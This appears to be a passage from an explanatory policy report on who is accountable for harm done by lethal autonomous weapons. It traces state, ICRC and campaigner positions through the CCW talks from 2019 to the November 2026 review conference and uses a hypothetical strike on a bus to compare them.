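Beyond that, the United Nations recorded several positions on accountability:

- Several states said that commanders answer for all uses of force under their command, whether by a human subordinate or a machine. This is close to the opposite of what Human Rights Watch argued in 2015.
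- Some replies expressed concern that autonomous weapons could undermine command responsibility, or make it even harder to hold people accountable for unlawful violence in war.
- One view was that accountability is possible only with human control, and that whoever authorises force must be able to predict and explain its effects. On that view there would be a gap for some autonomous weapons and not for others.

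The United Nations also recorded a split over the law in general. Several states wanted to strengthen it, some of them to fill what they saw as gaps in IHL, while others thought existing law was sufficient for autonomous weapons.

This shouldn't be treated as a vote on the accountability gap. A government may think the law of targeting needs more detail but be sure that courts can convict a reckless commander, which is roughly where the ICRC stood in 2016. Another may fear a gap but think that better training and testing would deal with it. Germany told a CCW meeting in 2016, in a statement that the ICRC quotes, that it would not accept an autonomous system deciding over life and death without any possibility of human intervention. Germany was saying what armies should be allowed to do, and we can't infer from this whether it thought a commander who ignored the rule would escape punishment.

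Even the statement governments agreed on, that "humans remain responsible", is ambiguous. Governments that deny the gap can endorse it as a description of the law, meaning that courts already have someone to convict, while those that fear the gap can endorse it as a demand that armies use only weapons for which someone will be answerable.

### The bus again

Campaigners still hold their position. Human Rights Watch (2024) told the Secretary-General that "there is an accountability gap" in both war and policing. The table compares how the published principles of Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and the United States would apply to the bus case, since none of them has given a view on that exact case. The Human Rights Watch entries use its 2015 argument, and the last row is the ICRC's own example.

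| What the commander did | Human Rights Watch | ICRC | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched because he wanted the passengers dead | Guilty, if a prosecutor can prove intent | Guilty | Responsible for targeting civilians |
| Launched over a bus route after reading that the munition mistook buses for troop carriers | Probably escapes conviction | Made an indiscriminate attack, and may be criminally liable | Depends on whether the launch was reasonable given the test reports |
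| Launched a well-tested munition that failed unforeseeably | No one can be convicted, and this is a gap | Hard to convict, and probably no violation | A malfunction, so no violation |
| Targeted a bus carrying soldiers, which returned to civilian use before the strike | Probably no one, unless he meant to kill civilians | A violation if he could reasonably have foreseen the change | Depends on what he knew when he launched |

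Much of the disagreement is about law, as the reckless commander's case best shows. Human Rights Watch thought in 2015 that he needed to intend a crime to be criminally liable, while the ICRC thought recklessness could be enough. A court could decide that question, or states could settle it by treaty. The parties disagree less about the unlucky commander than their language suggests. Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and the United States would all expect him to avoid prison, but Human Rights Watch calls this a gap, while the United States sees an accident that involved no unlawful act.

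Some of the remaining disagreement comes from different ideas of what the weapon is. The American paper bases its argument on homing missiles, and several governments told the United Nations that certain air and missile defence systems should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. But the answers in the table differ even though every column concerns the same weapon, so definitions can't be the whole explanation. The ICRC also believes it is already unlawful to use weapons whose behaviour no user can predict, which are the ones campaigners fear most. On that view, anyone who launched one would break the law by launching it, whatever it then hit.

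The ICRC and the United States both say that individuals, as well as states, answer for their decisions, so whether state responsibility is enough matters less than the governments' shorter replies suggest. But the United States leaves the choice of remedy to the state. It lists criminal liability as one of several mechanisms that a state "may use", alongside investigations and internal discipline, so the state whose army killed the passengers could decide that a reprimand was sufficient, whereas Human Rights Watch wants a trial. State responsibility would probably not help the unlucky commander's victims at all, because it arises only from a breach, and their families would have to rely on whatever the army chose to pay them.

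## What did states agree about human responsibility in 2019, and what has followed?

In November 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons, two of which concern who answers for what the weapons do. Under principle (b), human responsibility "for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should consider this across the weapon's whole life cycle. Under principle (d), they must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapon system in line with existing law, including by operating it within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

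The GGE had already affirmed both principles in 2018, in a list of "possible guiding principles". The 2019 version added only one paragraph, on how people and machines interact, according to Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019).

The principles create no new legal obligations, though principle (d) refers to law that already binds governments. The GGE affirmed them as guidance for its own work, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

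Governments supported the principle of human responsibility without agreeing on whether autonomy could lead to an accountability gap. The *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), is dated 8 November, the same month as the endorsement, and records "divergent views" on the question. The same paragraph notes that many delegations wanted humans to retain responsibility for the use of force.

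### A fact or a demand?

Both sides accept that accountability cannot pass to a machine. The words "must be retained" are ambiguous in the same way as "humans remain responsible". Governments that deny there is an accountability gap can read them as a statement of fact, while governments that fear one can read them as a demand. They read more naturally as a demand, since there is little point in telling people to keep a responsibility they cannot lose.

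The United States mostly treated principle (b) as a statement of fact. In its 2020 commentaries, it asked the GGE to explain how established rules of responsibility apply to these weapons. It proposed a list of people who answer for their own decisions under IHL and would not be legally excused by using a machine: designers, developers, officials who authorise a purchase or deployment, commanders and operators.

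On this reading, people are responsible for their decisions, but not for everything the weapon then does. If everyone on the American list acts reasonably and a munition still hits a bus, humans have retained responsibility for every decision, but nobody is to blame for the deaths.

In its commentary on principle (d), the United States also recommended procedures for reporting and investigating incidents, and punishment where appropriate. It wanted rigorous testing and training, so that commanders understand what a weapon is likely to do, and written doctrine that a state can use to judge commanders' conduct under its own law. It accepted that a commander may lawfully use a weapon that selects targets the commander did not know about, as long as the weapon hits military targets reliably enough. It did not say how reliable the weapon must be, but a munition that repeatedly mistook buses for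 troop carriers in tests would be unlikely to meet that condition over a town.

Article 36 wanted stronger rules, but it did not defend the claim that there was an accountability gap as Human Rights Watch had. It thought principle (d) was a useful answer to the claim that a gap would *necessarily* arise. In its view, any failure of accountability would result from how people had organised command, not from the technology alone. It also criticised some fellow campaigners for writing that weapons could not apply the rule of proportionality, since that rule imposes a duty on humans.

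Its own concern was that a commander might be accountable within the chain of command but "not reasonably responsible" for what happened. Suppose army doctrine lets munitions roam a whole district for a day. A captain launches one as instructed, and it hits a bus on a street she had no reason to think about. The army can discipline her and say that a human has answered for the strike, but much of the fault lies with whoever wrote the doctrine. Robert Sparrow had similarly objected to punishing officers for what they could not control.

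This is a stronger objection to the factual reading than the claim that no one will be held accountable, because it holds even if someone is. Article 36 also feared that armies would get used to the arrangement and spread responsibility so thinly that it no longer fell on anyone. It saw signs of this in working papers by the United Kingdom and Australia, which it thought relied on layers of bureaucratic procedure without answering the central questions.

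### From principle to draft rules

The GGE's 2022 report affirmed, in separate sentences, that states are responsible for all their internationally wrongful acts involving these weapons and that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. The sentence on states closely resembles one that the United States had proposed in 2020, adapted from the general law of state responsibility. The two sentences give a court little help in assigning blame, because they do not specify when a strike is wrongful or which breaches are crimes.

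From 2024 the GGE worked on a "rolling text", a draft of what an instrument might contain, which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is the version that governments took into their final year of talks. Its fifth part, Box V, deals with accountability:

- States, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions about the weapons.
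- States must ensure individual accountability in accordance with their obligations under IHL, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
- States should give operators controls they can understand, along with guidance and training in what the weapons can and cannot do.
- States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction.
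- States must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and to act on them.

The first of these paragraphs restates principle (b) as a fact, replacing "must be retained" with "remain". The second paragraph now contains the demand, in more specific terms. "Individual accountability" is close to what Human Rights Watch had wanted, because a state could not obviously satisfy it by paying compensation and punishing no one. But the duty is limited to a state's existing obligations, which require prosecution for war crimes but not for every careless mistake.

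Box V therefore does not settle whether the reckless commander, who had read the bad test reports, committed a war crime. It would improve the evidence, since training records could show what he knew and an investigation might establish why the munition selected the bus as a target. However, the army would be investigating itself, and Box V gives the passengers' families no right to claim anything. It also would not make the unlucky commander liable for the unforeseeable failure of his well-tested munition.

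The provisions on use, in an earlier part of the draft, might matter more for blame. They prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. They also advise states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects. Like those that Human Rights Watch proposes, these limits would make it harder to plead ignorance. Stop Killer Robots similarly told governments in March that meaningful accountability is possible only if humans have meaningful control (*Statement on Box V*, 2026).

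That part of the draft had already become weaker. The November 2024 version included a ban on using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a page from a Geneva-based policy observatory. By December 2025 the draft said only that such judgement and control "is needed" to comply with the law, and that states "should" ensure it.

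### Control, judgement or care

Governments disagreed even over this wording when the GGE met in March 2026. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" in place of human control.

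The GGE's last session, which began on 31 August, produced the compromise "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged governments on 1 September to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment". Greece also preferred the earlier wording, but United Nations transcripts record that it could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant, direct human control.

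The wording affects what an investigator would look for after the munition hit a bus. The table gives the most natural reading of each version.

| Wording | What an investigator would ask | Who could be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility "must be retained" (2019) | Which people decided to field and launch the munition? | Any of them, but the principle does not say what counts as a fault |
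| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (December 2025) | Could its users anticipate and limit its effects, and deactivate it in time? | The commander, and superiors who fielded a munition that nobody could control |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" (United States, March 2026) | Did the commander assess the available information honestly and carefully? | A dishonest or careless commander |
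| "Control and human judgment" (September 2026) | Much the same as in December 2025, unless Turkey's reading prevails | Much the same as in December 2025; on Turkey's reading, only those who breach existing IHL |

The American wording would still cover the reckless commander, because launching over a bus route after reading those test reports is not careful. It would probably clear a commander whose army had skipped the tests and told him the munition was reliable, because he acted in good faith on what he knew. A standard of control makes it easier to blame his superiors, because they gave him a weapon whose effects no one could anticipate. None of these phrases creates a crime, so a prosecutor would still have to prove the intent or knowledge that the charge requires.

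The text changed again in the session's last days. On 3 September the chair explained why he had removed a paragraph on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He said some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He had also amended paragraphs 45 and 46 to allow for "varying national obligations", and had shortened paragraph 46 to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. These were probably accountability provisions, judging by their place near the end of the text. The remark about internal matters would fit the duty to investigate incidents, which was the most practical part of Box V.

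The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the report still contained measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria complained at that meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

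### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE had recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse its draft elements and decide how the work should continue. When the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, states mainly disagreed about whether to begin negotiating binding rules.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes their aim as rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. By the middle of the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had counted 98 states in support (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

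The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, as Imogen Foulkes reported in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia kept blocking formal negotiations, so delegates continued their talks informally. Two EU diplomats said in a Politico report that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026). France suggested a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument".

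Negotiators announced a compromise on 21 November. The parties will "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons under IHL, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. According to Politico, the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The result could be a treaty protocol or optional guidelines, and any one of the 128 parties can block either. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement, while the ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

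If a binding protocol included the duty to "ensure individual accountability", a state that joined and then refused to investigate a strike on a bus would be in breach, and other parties could say so. In a set of guidelines, the same wording would have little more force than principle (d) has had since 2019.

Press accounts of the decision describe its timetable and legal form, but none mentions a provision on accountability. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the commander remains responsible for making sure that force is lawful, and remains accountable. She then said, "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." That remark supplied Stanciuc's headline about the failure to agree on a treaty, where it can sound like the campaigners' warning that no one will be held accountable.
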